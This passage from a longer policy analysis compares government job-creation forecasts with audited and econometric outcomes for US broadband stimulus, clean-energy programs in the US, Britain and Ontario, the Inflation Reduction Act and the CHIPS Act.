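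Later forecasters have used smaller effects. Deloitte's *Quantifying the Economic Impact of Closing the Digital Divide* (2021) estimates that ten more percentage points of broadband penetration in 2016 would have led to 806,000 more jobs in 2019. That is about 81,000 jobs per point after three years, while the 2007 estimate was 293,200 jobs per point after one year.

### What officials forecast in 2009

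The Recovery Act set aside $7.2 billion for broadband. The Broadband Technology Opportunities Program (BTOP), under the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), received $4.7 billion of it. The other $2.5 billion went to a rural program at the Department of Agriculture. BTOP paid mainly for "middle-mile" networks, which link a community to the internet's main lines. It also funded public computer centers and efforts to get more people online.

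The National Economic Council's *Recovery Act Investments in Broadband* (2009), which the White House released with the first awards, forecast "tens of thousands of jobs" in the near term from the whole $7.2 billion. Most would be in construction, and recipients had to substantially finish their projects within two years. For the longer term, the council cited a study by Raul Katz of Columbia Business School and Stephan Suter, which found that the investments could create hundreds of thousands of jobs over four years, partly through new businesses in areas that had lacked good service. NTIA's *Vice President Biden Announces Recovery Act Investments* announced a later round of awards in 2010 and repeated the "tens of thousands" forecast.

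Katz forecast 128,000 construction jobs over four years, or 32,000 a year, according to IP Carrier's *Will Rural Broadband Create Jobs* (2009), so the 128,000 figure counts job-years. Partanen (2009), in *Raul Katz on the Rural Broadband Stimulus*, cited researchers' total of "up to 260,000 new jobs". Katz also warned that broadband can destroy jobs, because it lets firms replace workers with equipment. The National Economic Council mentioned only the gains when it summarized his study.

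A forecast of "tens of thousands" is hard to get wrong because it has no unit and both 20,000 and 90,000 would fit. Wallsten, an economist at the Technology Policy Institute, doubted that anyone could check the jobs claims. "There is no way to measure that," he said in Benton's *Rural Broadband*, because nobody can tell which jobs would have existed without the stimulus.

### Construction jobs, counted and modeled

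The only count of jobs comes from the recipients' own reports. According to *Recovery Act* (2012), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, BTOP recipients reported about 20 full-time equivalent jobs in the first quarter of 2010 and about 4,500 in the second quarter of 2012, the highest figure up to then. Recipients in the Agriculture Department's program also reported about 4,500 that quarter, bringing the total to about 9,000 more than three years after Congress passed the law.

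Those were direct jobs only, so the total including suppliers' jobs could have reached the low tens of thousands. But the work came late for a program meant to fight a recession. Environmental reviews delayed some BTOP projects by up to six months, and one recipient waited up to nine months for railroads to let it lay cable on their land. The 2011 tsunami in Japan then caused a shortage of optical fiber.

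The consultancy ASR Analytics, which NTIA hired to evaluate BTOP, used a model to produce a much larger estimate. Its *Short-Term Economic Impacts Report* (2013) estimates that the program's $4.6 billion budget, including $1.2 billion that recipients had to find from other sources, created 79,189 direct, indirect and induced jobs. Each is a job-year, so over four years they would average about 20,000 jobs at a time.

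ASR Analytics estimated these jobs with the IMPLAN input-output model instead of counting workers. Its analysts assigned each line of the budget to an industry in the model and applied the model's multipliers. Some matches were loose. For example, the model had no "equipment" industry, so the analysts treated that spending as machinery rental and leasing. Their result works out to $58,000 per job-year. At the White House's 2009 rule of $92,000 per job-year, the same budget would have produced 50,000 job-years.

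The recipients' reports provide a rough check on the model. If BTOP employment rose in a straight line to mid-2012 and then held steady, recipients had paid for about 9,000 job-years by March 2013. The model estimates that the program had produced about 65,600 job-years by then. About 48,000 of those would come from federal money if its share of spending matched its share of the budget. That is more than five times the recipients' direct count, a high multiplier for a construction program. Either the recipients missed many of their contractors' workers or the model overestimates the jobs created per dollar.

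BTOP came much closer to its targets for physical work. ASR Analytics' *Social and Economic Impacts of the Broadband Technology Opportunities Program* (2014) lists what NTIA had planned and what recipients had delivered by the end of 2013:

| | Planned | Delivered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles of network | 115,000 | 109,137 | 0.95 |
| Schools, libraries and other institutions connected | 23,000 | 21,240 | 0.92 |
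| Public computer workstations | 41,000 | 46,000 | 1.12 |

The planned figures and the workstation count are rounded. Recipients could control these outputs and officials could count them, unlike jobs at businesses that might later use the network.

### Long-term jobs from a two-point gain

ASR Analytics published two estimates of those later jobs, one of at least 6,900 and the other of more than 22,000. Both start from a comparison of 408 counties served by BTOP networks, each matched with a similar county without BTOP service. Between June 2011 and June 2013, the share of people who could get broadband of at least 3 Mbps rose from 91.5% to 94.4% in the BTOP counties and from 92.3% to 93.2% in the others. The increase was 2.0 percentage points larger in the BTOP counties, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 3 points.

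This is a real comparison with a counterfactual, but its outcome is availability, not employment. To get from one to the other, the analysts multiplied the two points by effects from older research. The lower estimate uses a study that the Commerce Department had commissioned of ZIP codes around 2000. In that study, going from no broadband to some broadband went with 1.44% more job growth over four years, or 0.359% a year. The BTOP counties had about 97 million jobs, as the published result implies, so the calculation is

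96.7 million × 0.02 × 0.00359 ≈ 6,940 jobs in one year.

If the effect lasted four years, as in the older study, the total would be about 27,900.

The higher estimate relies on *Broadband and Local Growth* (Kolko 2010), which also studied ZIP code areas. It found that where broadband growth was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically differ), employment growth was higher by 0.085 standard deviations. The analysts converted two points of availability into standard deviations, multiplied by 0.085, and converted the result back into employment growth, which gave 22,949 jobs. They used standard deviations for counties, although Kolko had measured the relationship in much smaller areas.

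Both calculations assume that an old relationship between broadband and jobs still held under new conditions. The Commerce Department's study compared places with their first broadband to places that still had only dial-up. In the BTOP counties, more than nine people in ten already had service, and those who gained it may have been in places with few employers. The estimates are also too small to confirm or refute with payroll data, since even 22,949 jobs are only 0.02% of employment in those counties.

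The job estimate depends more on which older study the analysts chose than on anything the evaluation measured. If they had applied their reworded version of the 2007 estimate to the same two points, they would have reported 390,000 to 580,000 jobs a year.

The definition of broadband matters as well. The analysts repeated the calculation for the slower service that counted as broadband under the program's original funding rules, which almost 97% of people in the BTOP counties already had. They also tried other ways of matching counties and of correcting suspicious data. Three of the twelve versions show the range:

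| Version | Gain in availability (points) | Jobs in one year, from the Commerce Department study | Total jobs, from Kolko |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 Mbps, main method | 2.00 | 6,941 | 22,949 |
| Slower service, main method | 0.55 | 1,897 | 12,227 |
| Slower service, other matching and corrections | 0.08 | 294 | 2,386 |

The evaluation's summary gives the lower estimate as "at least 6,900", but 6,941 is the highest of the twelve one-year results, so "at least" makes sense only if the gains continue in later years. In the version with a 0.08-point gain, the confidence interval for availability includes zero, so the first step of the calculation is also in doubt.

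### The sample and the missing control group

In *New Study of Broadband Stimulus is not so Independent*, Wallsten (2015) objected to the evaluation for a different reason. NTIA had paid $5 million for a study it called independent, but the agency chose which projects the contractor would examine. Wallsten argued that a random sample would have been fine, but NTIA did not select the projects at random.

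ASR Analytics acknowledged this, explaining that NTIA wanted a broad range of projects and had not designed the sample for statistical analysis. NTIA chose the projects at the start of the study, before anyone knew the results, but it could still have favored the ones that looked most promising. Any such bias would have a large effect on the totals, because the counties in the sample account for only about 15% of the estimated long-term jobs. The analysts got the other 85% by assuming that networks they had not studied raised availability by the same two points, across counties that together had about 185 million people.

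Six years earlier, Wallsten had proposed two ways to avoid the problem, but NTIA used neither. He preferred that NTIA reject the weakest applications and choose at random among the rest. If the losing applicants built their networks anyway, that would show the grants were paying for networks that would have been built without them. As a fallback, he suggested that NTIA rank the applications, fund them from the top until the money ran out, and track the applicants that just missed.

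Prieger and Hauge (2015) had no such control group in *Evaluating the Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act's BTOP Program*. They studied how many households subscribed to broadband, rather than jobs, and compared each county's BTOP spending per household with the change in home broadband connections. At first the program seemed to work well, as grants for promoting adoption appeared to add a subscriber for every $40 to $116 spent.

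But subscriptions were rising almost everywhere in those years. BTOP spending also rose from zero in every county, at least on paper, because a few grants covered the whole nation. The two would therefore look related even if the spending had no effect. Once Prieger and Hauge controlled for the general trend, most of the effect was no longer statistically significant. The estimated cost per added subscriber jumped to $667 under one definition of broadband and $8,611 under another, and neither figure was reliable. They also compared counties that had received adoption grants with counties that had received little or nothing. None of the six estimates was significant, and two were negative.

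These results leave the effect on adoption uncertain rather than proving it was zero. Many grants covered several counties or a whole state, so Prieger and Hauge had to guess how much each county received. Their findings are also compatible with a gain in availability of two percentage points. If 60% of the households that gained access subscribed, adoption would rise by 1.2 percentage points, which is hard to detect while subscriptions are growing by several points a year. Still, most of the long-term jobs were supposed to come from people and businesses using the new connections, and the evidence that more households subscribed is weak. Businesses, schools and hospitals may have benefited more, but a count of home subscriptions would miss those gains.

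### BEAD and the switch from fiber

The current US program is the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which NTIA also runs. Congress gave it $42.45 billion in 2021, about nine times BTOP's appropriation. BEAD's original rules favored fiber, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department removed that preference and told states to hold another round of bidding, in which satellite and wireless companies could compete on more equal terms.

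The redesign affects construction jobs and long-term jobs differently. Fiber needs crews to dig trenches and string cable along poles, while a satellite customer needs little more than a dish. A construction forecast that assumed mostly fiber is therefore too high for any state that switched many homes to satellite, even if all those homes get service. Long-term jobs depend on whether people subscribe and what they can do with the connection, so the redesign could reduce them less than construction jobs if the cheaper service is fast and affordable enough.

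## Clean-energy programs

The Recovery Act devoted about $90 billion to clean energy, more than ten times what it gave to broadband. Officials set job targets for some of the clean-energy programs, and auditors and reporters later compared those targets with counts of people at work. Britain and the Canadian province of Ontario made similar forecasts for their own programs. All four programs examined here were far short of their headline job numbers when checked, although part of each gap comes from what was counted. Economists who studied the Recovery Act's green spending years later found signs of much larger job gains, mostly after 2012.

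### Loan guarantees and the workers at Ford

In 2011 the US Energy Department said a $38.6 billion loan guarantee program would create or save more than 65,000 jobs once all 42 projects were financed and complete. Under a loan guarantee, taxpayers repay the lenders if a project fails. Later that year, with almost half the money committed, the department had counted 3,545 new permanent jobs, according to CBS News' *$38B loan program not giving much bang for buck*.

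Dividing 3,545 jobs by the target of 65,000 gives a realization ratio of 0.05, but the target included jobs that already existed. Ford had borrowed $5.9 billion to refit factories in five states for more fuel-efficient vehicles, and the department counted 33,000 Ford jobs, about half the company's US workforce, as saved. If the outcome should include those jobs too, the program had reached 56% of its target with about half the money, which is on schedule. Leaving Ford out of both numbers gives 3,545 of about 32,000, or 11%.

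How many jobs the loan saved depends almost entirely on what Ford would have done without it. A Ford spokeswoman said that more flexible factories were helping the company keep the 33,000 jobs, but several economists doubted that the loan had saved that many. It may well have saved some, but the department's figure assumes that all 33,000 workers would otherwise have lost their jobs.

The borrowers' own plans are a better guide to new jobs. The 20 companies with loans at that point had promised a total of 8,050 new permanent jobs. If they kept every promise, and the rest of the money produced the same number, the program would create about 16,000. Power plants cost a lot to build but need few people to run them. BrightSource Energy, a solar developer with a $1.6 billion guarantee, employed 700 construction workers in 2011 but planned to have only 86 permanent staff. Half of the 20 companies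 had not yet created or saved any permanent jobs, in several cases because their loans were new, so the count of 3,545 would probably rise.

The department replied that its figures left out "tens of thousands of indirect jobs" at suppliers, as well as jobs that depended on America keeping up with China. It also pointed to 7,391 temporary construction jobs. The supplier jobs are real, but they can't count toward the department's target because, by its own account, the target did not include them.

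After two companies turned down its offers, the department cut the target to about 60,000 jobs. CBS News calculated that this came to about $640,000 in guarantees per job. Excluding Ford's loan and workers raises the figure to about $1.2 million. Neither figure is comparable with the White House's $92,000 per job-year, because a guarantee costs taxpayers money only when a borrower defaults, as the solar-panel maker Solyndra did in 2011.

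### Training for green jobs

The Recovery Act also provided $500 million to prepare people for work in energy efficiency and renewable energy, most of it for 97 training grants. The Labor Department's Office of Inspector General (2012), in *Recovery Act: Green Jobs Program Reports Limited Success*, compared the grant recipients' plans with what they had reported by the end of June 2012:

| | Planned | Reported | Ratio |
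|---|---|---|---|
| People served | 126,493 | 113,247 | 0.90 |
| People placed in jobs | 81,254 | 30,857 | 0.38 |
| People who kept a job for six months | 71,017 | 11,613 | 0.16 |

As with the broadband grants, recipients came close to their targets for what they controlled, in this case enrollment, but missed the targets that depended on employers.

The agency in charge of the grants objected that the audit did not fully capture the program's results. It had told the auditors a year earlier that it expected performance to increase significantly, and some grants did not end until July 2013. The objection is partly valid, because recipients had spent only about 75% of the money. But a program on schedule would have placed about 61,000 people by then, and recipients reported about half that number, 30,857.

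The six-month ratio understates the program's results even more, because nobody placed in 2012 could have kept a job for six months by June. Recipients reported that 49% of the people placed early enough to count had stayed in work. The agency checked a smaller, earlier group against official employment records and found that 86% had, close to the 87% assumed in the original plan. Trainers may have lost touch with people who were still working, in which case the main problem was finding jobs for trainees in the first place.

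The placements also included many people who already had jobs. Of the 81,354 people who finished training, 52% were employed when they started. The agency's rules let recipients count these workers as placements if they moved to a new position that used the training, even with the same employer. They made up 11,657 of the 30,857 placements. The other 19,200 were people without jobs who found one, equal to 24% of the target. The agency wanted credit for workers who had kept their jobs because of the training, but the auditors reviewed 81 already-employed trainees and found no evidence that any had needed it to keep a job, get full-time work or advance.

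Record-keeping was poor as well. The auditors visited eight recipients, who could not document 24% of the sampled placements or 44% of the sampled six-month retentions. Those percentages apply only to the eight, and a missing document doesn't prove a job never existed. But the reported placements are the only evidence for most of the program. Even a correct placement total would not be a count of jobs created, because a trained installer may fill a vacancy that someone else would have taken.

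### The Green Homes Grant in job-years

The British government's two estimates for the Green Homes Grant cover different lengths of time, and converting both to job-years doubles the ratio:

| | Jobs | Duration | Job-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast in 2020 | 82,500 | 6 months | 41,250 |
| Estimate in 2021 | 5,600 | 12 months | 5,600 |
| Ratio | 0.07 | | 0.14 |

Either way, the shortfall is large, and most of it comes from money the government never spent. Officials originally expected to spend £1.5 billion upgrading 600,000 homes. When the National Audit Office reported in September 2021, officials expected to upgrade 47,500 homes and spend £314 million, including £50.5 million on running the scheme. The auditors found no reliable data on jobs. Since officials modeled both job figures from spending, the 0.14 mainly measures how much less work the government paid for.

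The figure of 42,000 jobs that sometimes appears in accounts of the Green Homes scheme is for three other programs that the government announced at the same time. These programs covered public buildings, local-authority housing grants and social housing, and had £1.56 billion between them. The figure is easy to confuse with the original Green Homes forecast of 41,250 job-years. Both are modeled forecasts, so the 42,000 figure doesn't show how many jobs any of the four programs created.

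The National Audit Office blames the failure mainly on haste. The Treasury asked for ideas in June 2020 and wanted the scheme open by September, shortly before it expected its pandemic wage subsidies to end. That left 12 weeks to design the scheme, consult installers and hire a contractor to run it. Officials had first proposed a two-year scheme, but the Treasury rejected it because it wanted jobs quickly. The department's investment committee then rejected the business case, partly because it doubted that anyone could spend £1.5 billion by March. The department's top official approved the launch anyway, citing the economic emergency.

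Those doubts were well founded. None of the bidders for the contract thought the digital application system could be finished before the launch, and it was still incomplete when the scheme closed. Staff processed many applications by hand, and people who applied on the opening day waited an average of 138 days for a voucher. By August 2021, 52% of the applications with a decision had been rejected by the contractor or withdrawn by the applicant.

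Too few installers took part. To limit fraud and bad workmanship, the government admitted only certified firms, and many saw little point in paying for certification to join a six-month scheme. Five weeks after the launch, only 248 firms had registered. Homeowners showed more interest, but still too little to meet the forecast. They applied for vouchers for 113,738 homes, so the scheme would have reached less than a fifth of its target even if the contractor had approved every application. Reports of delays may have put others off.

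Officials also had to choose between fast job creation and large carbon savings. Homeowners had to install insulation or low-carbon heating before they could claim for doors or windows. Britain already had plenty of window fitters, so paying for windows would probably have supported jobs sooner. But many people buy new windows without a grant, so more of the money would have paid for work that would have happened anyway. The rule slowed the scheme but probably made each job it supported more likely to be additional, a benefit that a forecast of gross jobs does not measure.

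### Ontario's 50,000 jobs

Ontario's Green Energy Act of 2009 guaranteed high prices to producers of wind and solar power. The province's energy ministry expected it to support more than 50,000 direct and indirect jobs over three years. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Electricity Sector—Renewable Energy Initiatives* (2011) breaks down that forecast. About 40,000 of the jobs were in renewable energy, and the rest were in conservation and grid upgrades. Of the 40,000, about 30,000 were construction jobs lasting one to three years, and only 10,000 were long-term jobs in manufacturing, operations, maintenance and engineering. Even if the forecast was exactly right, a count taken after construction ended would show only a quarter of the 40,000 renewable energy jobs.

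The auditor criticized the forecast but did not count jobs. *On Track To Grow Clean Energy Economy* (2011) repeats the figures in the province's progress report, which said that over 13,000 jobs had been created by mid-2011 and that the province was "on track" for 50,000 by the end of 2012. The 13,000 jobs were about a quarter of that total, two years after the act passed. This is weak evidence because it comes from the government that made the forecast.

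Limited grid capacity was one likely cause of delay. By April 2011, more than 3,000 applications for renewable projects were waiting because the existing lines could not carry their power. The projects had a combined capacity of 10,400 megawatts, but the lines planned at the time could have carried only about 2,400 of that. New lines take five to seven years to build, so most of the projects had little chance of employing anyone by 2012.

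The auditor mainly criticized the ministry for leaving job losses out of its forecast. Closing the province's coal plants would eliminate up to 2,300 jobs. Higher electricity prices could eliminate many more, because factories and shops would have less to spend on other things. In 2009 the ministry expected the act to raise household bills by about 1% a year. By late 2010 it expected increases of 7.9% a year for five years, and attributed 56% of the increase to renewable energy, partly because it now planned for far more of it.

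The auditor cited two foreign studies to show that job losses could be large. A Spanish study found about two jobs lost for each one created, and a British study found about four. At the Spanish rate, creating 40,000 renewable energy jobs in Ontario would have eliminated about 80,000 others. These studies give a reason to estimate Ontario's losses but can't replace an estimate, because the result depends on how much prices rise and which industries pay the higher prices. The ministry confirmed that it had never estimated possible job losses. It said it had used the government's standard multipliers and had always described the 50,000 jobs as a mix of long-term and short-term jobs.

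### Jobs that appeared after 2012

All four of those checks came within about three and a half years of the program's start. Popp, Vona and colleagues (2021), in *The Employment Impact of a Green Fiscal Push*, looked much later and found what may be a large gain. They studied about $61 billion of Recovery Act contracts, grants and loans from the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency, leaving out tax credits. They compared 587 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labor market, to see whether employment had grown more since 2008 in zones with more green money. In simplified form, the relationship is

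log(employment in a given year ÷ employment in 2008) = constant + *b* × log(green spending per resident) + other factors.

The other factors include each zone's industries, earlier growth, workforce skills, and potential for wind and solar power. Zones that received more green money also tended to receive more of the other stimulus money, so the economists sorted the zones into twenty groups by the amount of other stimulus money and compared zones within each group.

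They estimated *b* separately for the stimulus years, 2009 to 2012, and for 2013 to 2017. They also estimated it for 2005 to 2007, as a test like Ford's for the broadband regression: any "effect" in those years shows that the money went to places that were already growing faster. Converted into jobs per year for each $1 million, the results for total employment are:

| | 2005–2007 | 2009–2012 | 2013–2017 | 2013–2017, less the earlier trend |
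|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing zones within a state | 11.5 | 11.2 | 20.8 | 8.9 |
| Comparing zones within a larger region | 7.4 | 7.4 | 18.0 | 10.5 |

The last column gives the economists' own estimates, which differ slightly from a simple subtraction. In both rows, the apparent gain during the stimulus years is no larger than the gain before it, so there is no sign of extra jobs up to 2012. The later gain is larger, and the economists' headline estimate is a little over 10 jobs per $1 million. Brookings' *The employment impact of a green fiscal push* (2021), a summary for general readers, puts this gain at 640,000 jobs a year by 2017.

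Subtracting the earlier trend makes the estimate less biased but very imprecise. The estimate of 10.5 jobs per $1 million has a standard error of 9.5, which gives a 95% range of about −8 to 29. In the final version, *The Employment Impact of Green Fiscal Push* (2022), Popp and colleagues gave a plausible range of zero to 25 jobs per $1 million, which they called "extremely wide." For $61 billion, that is zero to 1.5 million jobs. The Brookings summary describes the earlier draft, so it gives the 640,000 figure without the range.

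Popp and colleagues estimate about ten jobs per $1 million in each of five years, or more than 50 job-years, at about $19,000 per job-year. The White House's rule of $92,000 per job-year works out to only about 11 job-years per $1 million. Because $19,000 is too little to pay most full-time workers for a year, most of the jobs must have come from private investment if the estimate is right. The grants would have set off that investment, and it would have continued after the public money ran out.

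The study doesn't show whether the Council of Economic Advisers' forecast for 2009 to 2012 was right, either. That forecast implies about two jobs a year for each $1 million. The study's estimate for those years, after subtracting the earlier trend, is 0.3 jobs, with a 95% range of about −8 to 8.

Two economists published critiques alongside the final version. Chodorow-Reich (2021) argued that the start was slow because the Energy Department had paid out only about a quarter of its stimulus money by the end of 2010. He thought it plausible that the spending raised total employment in 2011 and 2012, when many people were still out of work. He was much more doubtful that any gains lasted into the late 2010s, when the money was gone and few workers were idle. He concluded that the study gave him little reason to change his view that the long-run effects were small.

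Ramey (2021) pointed out that the study can count jobs that moved from one zone to another as gains. She also compared the result with research on the Recovery Act's highway money, which found that the effect peaked at two highway construction jobs per $1 million in 2010 and then slowly fell to zero. Green spending would have to work very differently from road building to produce gains that kept growing for years.

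Her alternative explanation is rooftop solar. Federal tax credits covered 30% of the cost of installing panels throughout the period, and panel prices fell by 70% in a decade. Solar employment rose slowly at first, grew faster after 2012 and leveled off around 2016, much like the gains in the study. If the green money went to places well suited to solar power, the tax credits and cheap panels could have produced the same pattern without that money. Popp and colleagues accounted for each zone's solar potential, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because officials may have known things about a place's prospects beyond its solar potential.

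The evidence is better for particular kinds of work. Zones with more green money gained about 10 or 11 manual jobs per $1 million after 2012, and manual employment there had not been growing unusually fast before the recession. Manual workers' wages did not rise. In zones where more workers already had the technical skills that green jobs need, the job gains were twice the average in the draft and 40% above average in the final version. However, other jobs may have been lost as manual jobs grew, and the estimates for total employment are too imprecise to show whether this happened.

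The study is good evidence that two or three years can be too soon to judge a clean-energy program. It gives much weaker support to the original forecasts, because officials had promised that the jobs would come during the recession.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

Forecasts for the Inflation Reduction Act, the US climate and energy law of 2022, covered a decade. The BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups that supported the law, commissioned the estimate of 9.1 million job-years by Pollin and colleagues. The alliance's *9 Million Jobs from Climate Action* restated this as "more than 9 million good jobs over the next decade", though it also gave the average of nearly one million a year. Harris gave the same two numbers in testimony to the Senate Finance Committee and attributed 5 million of the jobs to clean-energy investments.

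*Economy-wide Impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act Energy Provisions*, published by the wind and solar industry's association, ACP, forecasts 13.7 million jobs over ten years from the energy tax credits alone. That is 50% more than the BlueGreen figure, which covers more than 100 programs. Two groups on the same side of the debate therefore differed by millions of jobs from the start.

President Trump froze payments under the law on his first day back in office in January 2025, and in July he signed another law that repealed much of its support for clean energy. *One Year Since the One Big Beautiful Bill*, by E2, a business group that favors clean energy, lists 216 large projects that companies canceled, closed or scaled back between January 2025 and May 2026. It estimates that these decisions led to the loss of 468,000 jobs.

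E2's total of about 468,000 jobs has the same faults as many job forecasts. It adds about 124,500 construction jobs, which would have lasted five years, to 343,500 jobs operating the finished projects. E2's consultants calculated both figures with the IMPLAN input-output model, and only about 103,000 of the total are direct jobs. For each direct job in operations, the total includes five more at suppliers and in the wider economy. Electric vehicles account for three-quarters of the operating jobs.

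The estimate also counts every project on the list as a loss from the repeal. Some companies would have canceled anyway, for example because electric cars sold more slowly than they had hoped. An analyst who subtracts deadweight from a subsidy's gains should also subtract it from the losses after repeal, and count only the projects that would otherwise have survived. A list of cancellations doesn't show which projects those are.

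These losses can't be subtracted from E2's earlier estimate that 338 projects linked to the law would support 621,000 jobs, because the two lists cover different jobs. E2 expected those projects to provide about 154,000 permanent jobs, but it now counts 343,500 operating jobs as lost. The newer list must therefore include many jobs that were never in the older forecast, such as those at existing factories that closed or shrank.

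The 216 canceled projects would have involved $68 billion of capital investment, about 7% of the decade's expected spending of $984 billion, which was forecast to support 9.1 million job-years. Most of the forecast jobs depended on projects that no company had announced by 2025, and a list of cancellations will not include any of those that the repeal prevents.

### Whether a repeal counts as forecast error

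A forecaster can reasonably say that the job estimates for the Inflation Reduction Act were conditional. Pollin, Wicks-Lim and colleagues estimated in *Employment Impacts of New U.S. Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Infrastructure Laws* that the act and two other laws would generate 2.9 million jobs "as long as spending for these programs continues". The spending did not continue as planned, so a low total in 2032 won't show that they misjudged the number of jobs per dollar. Checking that would require comparing the money actually spent with the jobs it produced.

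For people who used the forecast to make plans, the partial repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act does count as a forecasting error. A technical college that opened a course for battery workers needed to know how many jobs there would be, whoever was in government. Partial repeal was an obvious risk, because the law passed without a single Republican vote and its ten-year forecast covered two presidential elections. Most of the blame belongs to whoever announced the total without saying that it depended on the law staying in place.

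Forecasters could have included the risk. Suppose that in 2022 one of them had put the chance of repeal after three years at 40%, and had assumed that a repeal would eliminate half of the jobs in the remaining seven. The expected total would have been

9.12 million × (1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 7.8 million job-years.

The percentages are invented, and the adjustment is modest because the law would probably have survived in most cases. But a published range with a low estimate for repeal would have shown the college a risk that the "9 million jobs" figure left out.

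Ending a program early doesn't always excuse a government's forecast. British ministers closed their own Green Homes Grant six months after opening it because it was working badly, and their forecast had assumed that they could run it.

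## Semiconductor programs

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. It provided $52.7 billion for making and researching computer chips, including $39 billion for building and modernizing factories. Companies could also claim a tax credit for 25% of what they invested, which Congress later raised to 35%. The factory money has survived the change of government better than the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy subsidies. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) identifies no factory award that the Trump administration had publicly canceled or cut by July 2026. But most of the factories are unfinished, so any check of the job forecasts is preliminary.

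### Forecasts with and without builders

Only one of the best-known national forecasts is official. *Building the U.S. Semiconductor Workforce* (2025), from CHIPS for America, the Commerce Department program that funds the projects, promises "approximately 125,000 good jobs" from them. Officials did not say when that total would be reached, how long the jobs would last, or how many would be in building factories rather than working in them.

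Many of the 125,000 jobs are probably in construction. American chipmakers employed about 203,000 people when the law passed, so 125,000 permanent factory jobs would have enlarged the industry by about 60%. Gary Hufbauer and Megan Hogan of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, expected about 93,000 construction jobs and 43,000 permanent ones, as Wiseman (2025) reported in *Biden's big semiconductor law will ramp up US chip production*. Their total of 136,000 mixes temporary and permanent jobs, but it is close to the official figure.

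Hufbauer and Hogan put the cost to taxpayers at about $185,000 per job per year, twice the average salary in the industry. If that refers to the permanent jobs, the total is $8 billion a year, or $80 billion over ten years, which is roughly what Congress expected to spend on direct funding and tax credits combined. If the factories ran for twenty years, the same spending would come to half as much per job per year.

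In May 2021, before the CHIPS Act became law, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for chipmakers, forecast 42,000 new jobs in the industry (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025, *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*). That is almost the same as Peterson's estimate of permanent jobs and only a third of the official total, even though a lobby group has every reason to publish a high number. According to the association's January 2026 tally, reposted in Granted AI's *Semiconductor Supply Chain Investments*, chip projects announced since 2020 will create and support over 525,000 jobs. That total includes 71,000 jobs in the facilities and 122,000 in construction, and the rest are jobs that the projects "support" elsewhere.

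Local forecasts also rely heavily on jobs outside the factory. The biggest project is in Phoenix, Arizona, where Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading maker of advanced chips, is building a group of plants. *How the semiconductor boom and ASU are transforming Arizona's economy* (ASU News, 2025) cites a regional development group's forecast of 6,000 jobs at the first three plants, plus five in other industries for each of those, which makes 36,000 in total. CHIPS for America estimated 38,000 jobs for all its Arizona projects, including factories for Intel, the largest American chipmaker.

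### Chip jobs that came before the money

Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen used county payroll data from 2015 to early 2025 to estimate how many jobs the law had created. They used a version of difference-in-differences that gives more weight to comparison counties whose employment had followed a similar trend before the law. They ran the comparison separately for all counties with chip facilities and for counties with a fabrication plant, or "fab", where the chips themselves are made. Fabs received most of the money.

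| | All counties with chip facilities | Counties with a fab |
|---|---|---|
| Number of counties | 149 | 83 |
| Compared with | 752 other high-tech counties | 66 chip counties without a fab |
| Extra chip jobs per county | 110 | 180 |
| Extra jobs per county in chip equipment and materials | 16 | 27 |
| Extra jobs per county at other suppliers | 54 | −48 |
| Extra construction jobs per county | 136 | 203 |
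| National total, chip jobs | 16,390 | 14,940 |
| National total, related jobs | 30,694 | 15,106 |

The two national totals for chip jobs are close, at about 15,000 to 16,000, but neither is precise. The 95% range for the first is about 6,000 to 27,000. The estimates of related jobs are even less certain. The December 2025 draft of *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* estimated 28,000 to 35,000, and the final version estimated 15,000 to 30,000. Most of these jobs are in construction. For suppliers, one comparison shows a gain in jobs and the other shows a loss.

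The direct gain gives a realization ratio of about 0.37 against the industry association's forecast of 42,000 jobs. Nearly all the growth came between June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill, and August 2022, when Biden signed the final one. The first major awards came in November 2024. Without this strange timing, the ratio would be a respectable start for a program whose plants have mostly yet to open.

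Erten and colleagues think companies hired early because they expected the subsidies. Chipmakers' share prices jumped on May 19, 2021, the day after the earlier bill appeared in the Senate. Two months later, at a press conference with the senator who had introduced the bill, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries said it would spend $1 billion expanding its existing site in New York and add about 1,000 workers there. Expanding an existing plant takes less time than building a new one, so job growth within a year is plausible.

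Two economists published comments with the study. One of them, Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, pointed out that the comparison counties never had more than 3,000 chip workers in total. Chip employment there could hardly rise or fall, so subtracting its change from the change in the chip counties makes almost no difference. The estimate is in effect the average increase in the chip counties, including any part that would have happened without the law. The county data also leave out about a quarter of the industry's workers, because the government withholds figures that could identify a single employer.

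Chodorow-Reich then made a better comparison, with national employment in other high-tech industries, and still found that chip jobs had grown unusually fast, but he was less sure why. The global chip shortage in 2021 was a reason for manufacturers everywhere to hire and for Congress to act. Erten and colleagues had already argued against this explanation, because the shortage was severe by late 2020, months before the hiring began, and employment in Canada's small chip industry showed no similar jump. However, Chodorow-Reich found a pattern much like the American one in Germany. After he removed the jumps caused by changes in how statisticians classified factories, German chip employment was flat until early 2021, grew through 2022 and shrank in 2024. He also suggested that both causes may have been necessary, with the shortage making companies expand somewhere and the expected subsidies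 making them choose the United States.

The other discussant, Pinelopi Goldberg, objected to calling the gains a benefit of the policy because they had almost entirely disappeared by February 2025. Some companies may have hired to strengthen their bids for grants. She also noted that total employment had not clearly risen in the chip counties, so the new workers may have come from other local employers. One comparison shows about 2,200 fewer jobs per county and the other 8,500 more, but neither estimate is statistically reliable by the usual standard.

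At the conference where the study was presented, Justin Wolfers said that many economists would treat an effect that came before its cause as a failed test. The broadband regression failed Ford's test in this way. The CHIPS result is more credible than the broadband one because chip employment had been flat for years and began to rise at about the time the bill appeared. Erten added that she and her colleagues had also compared places that later received awards with places that did not, and had found a smaller increase. One would expect a smaller effect if the shortage explained part of the hiring.

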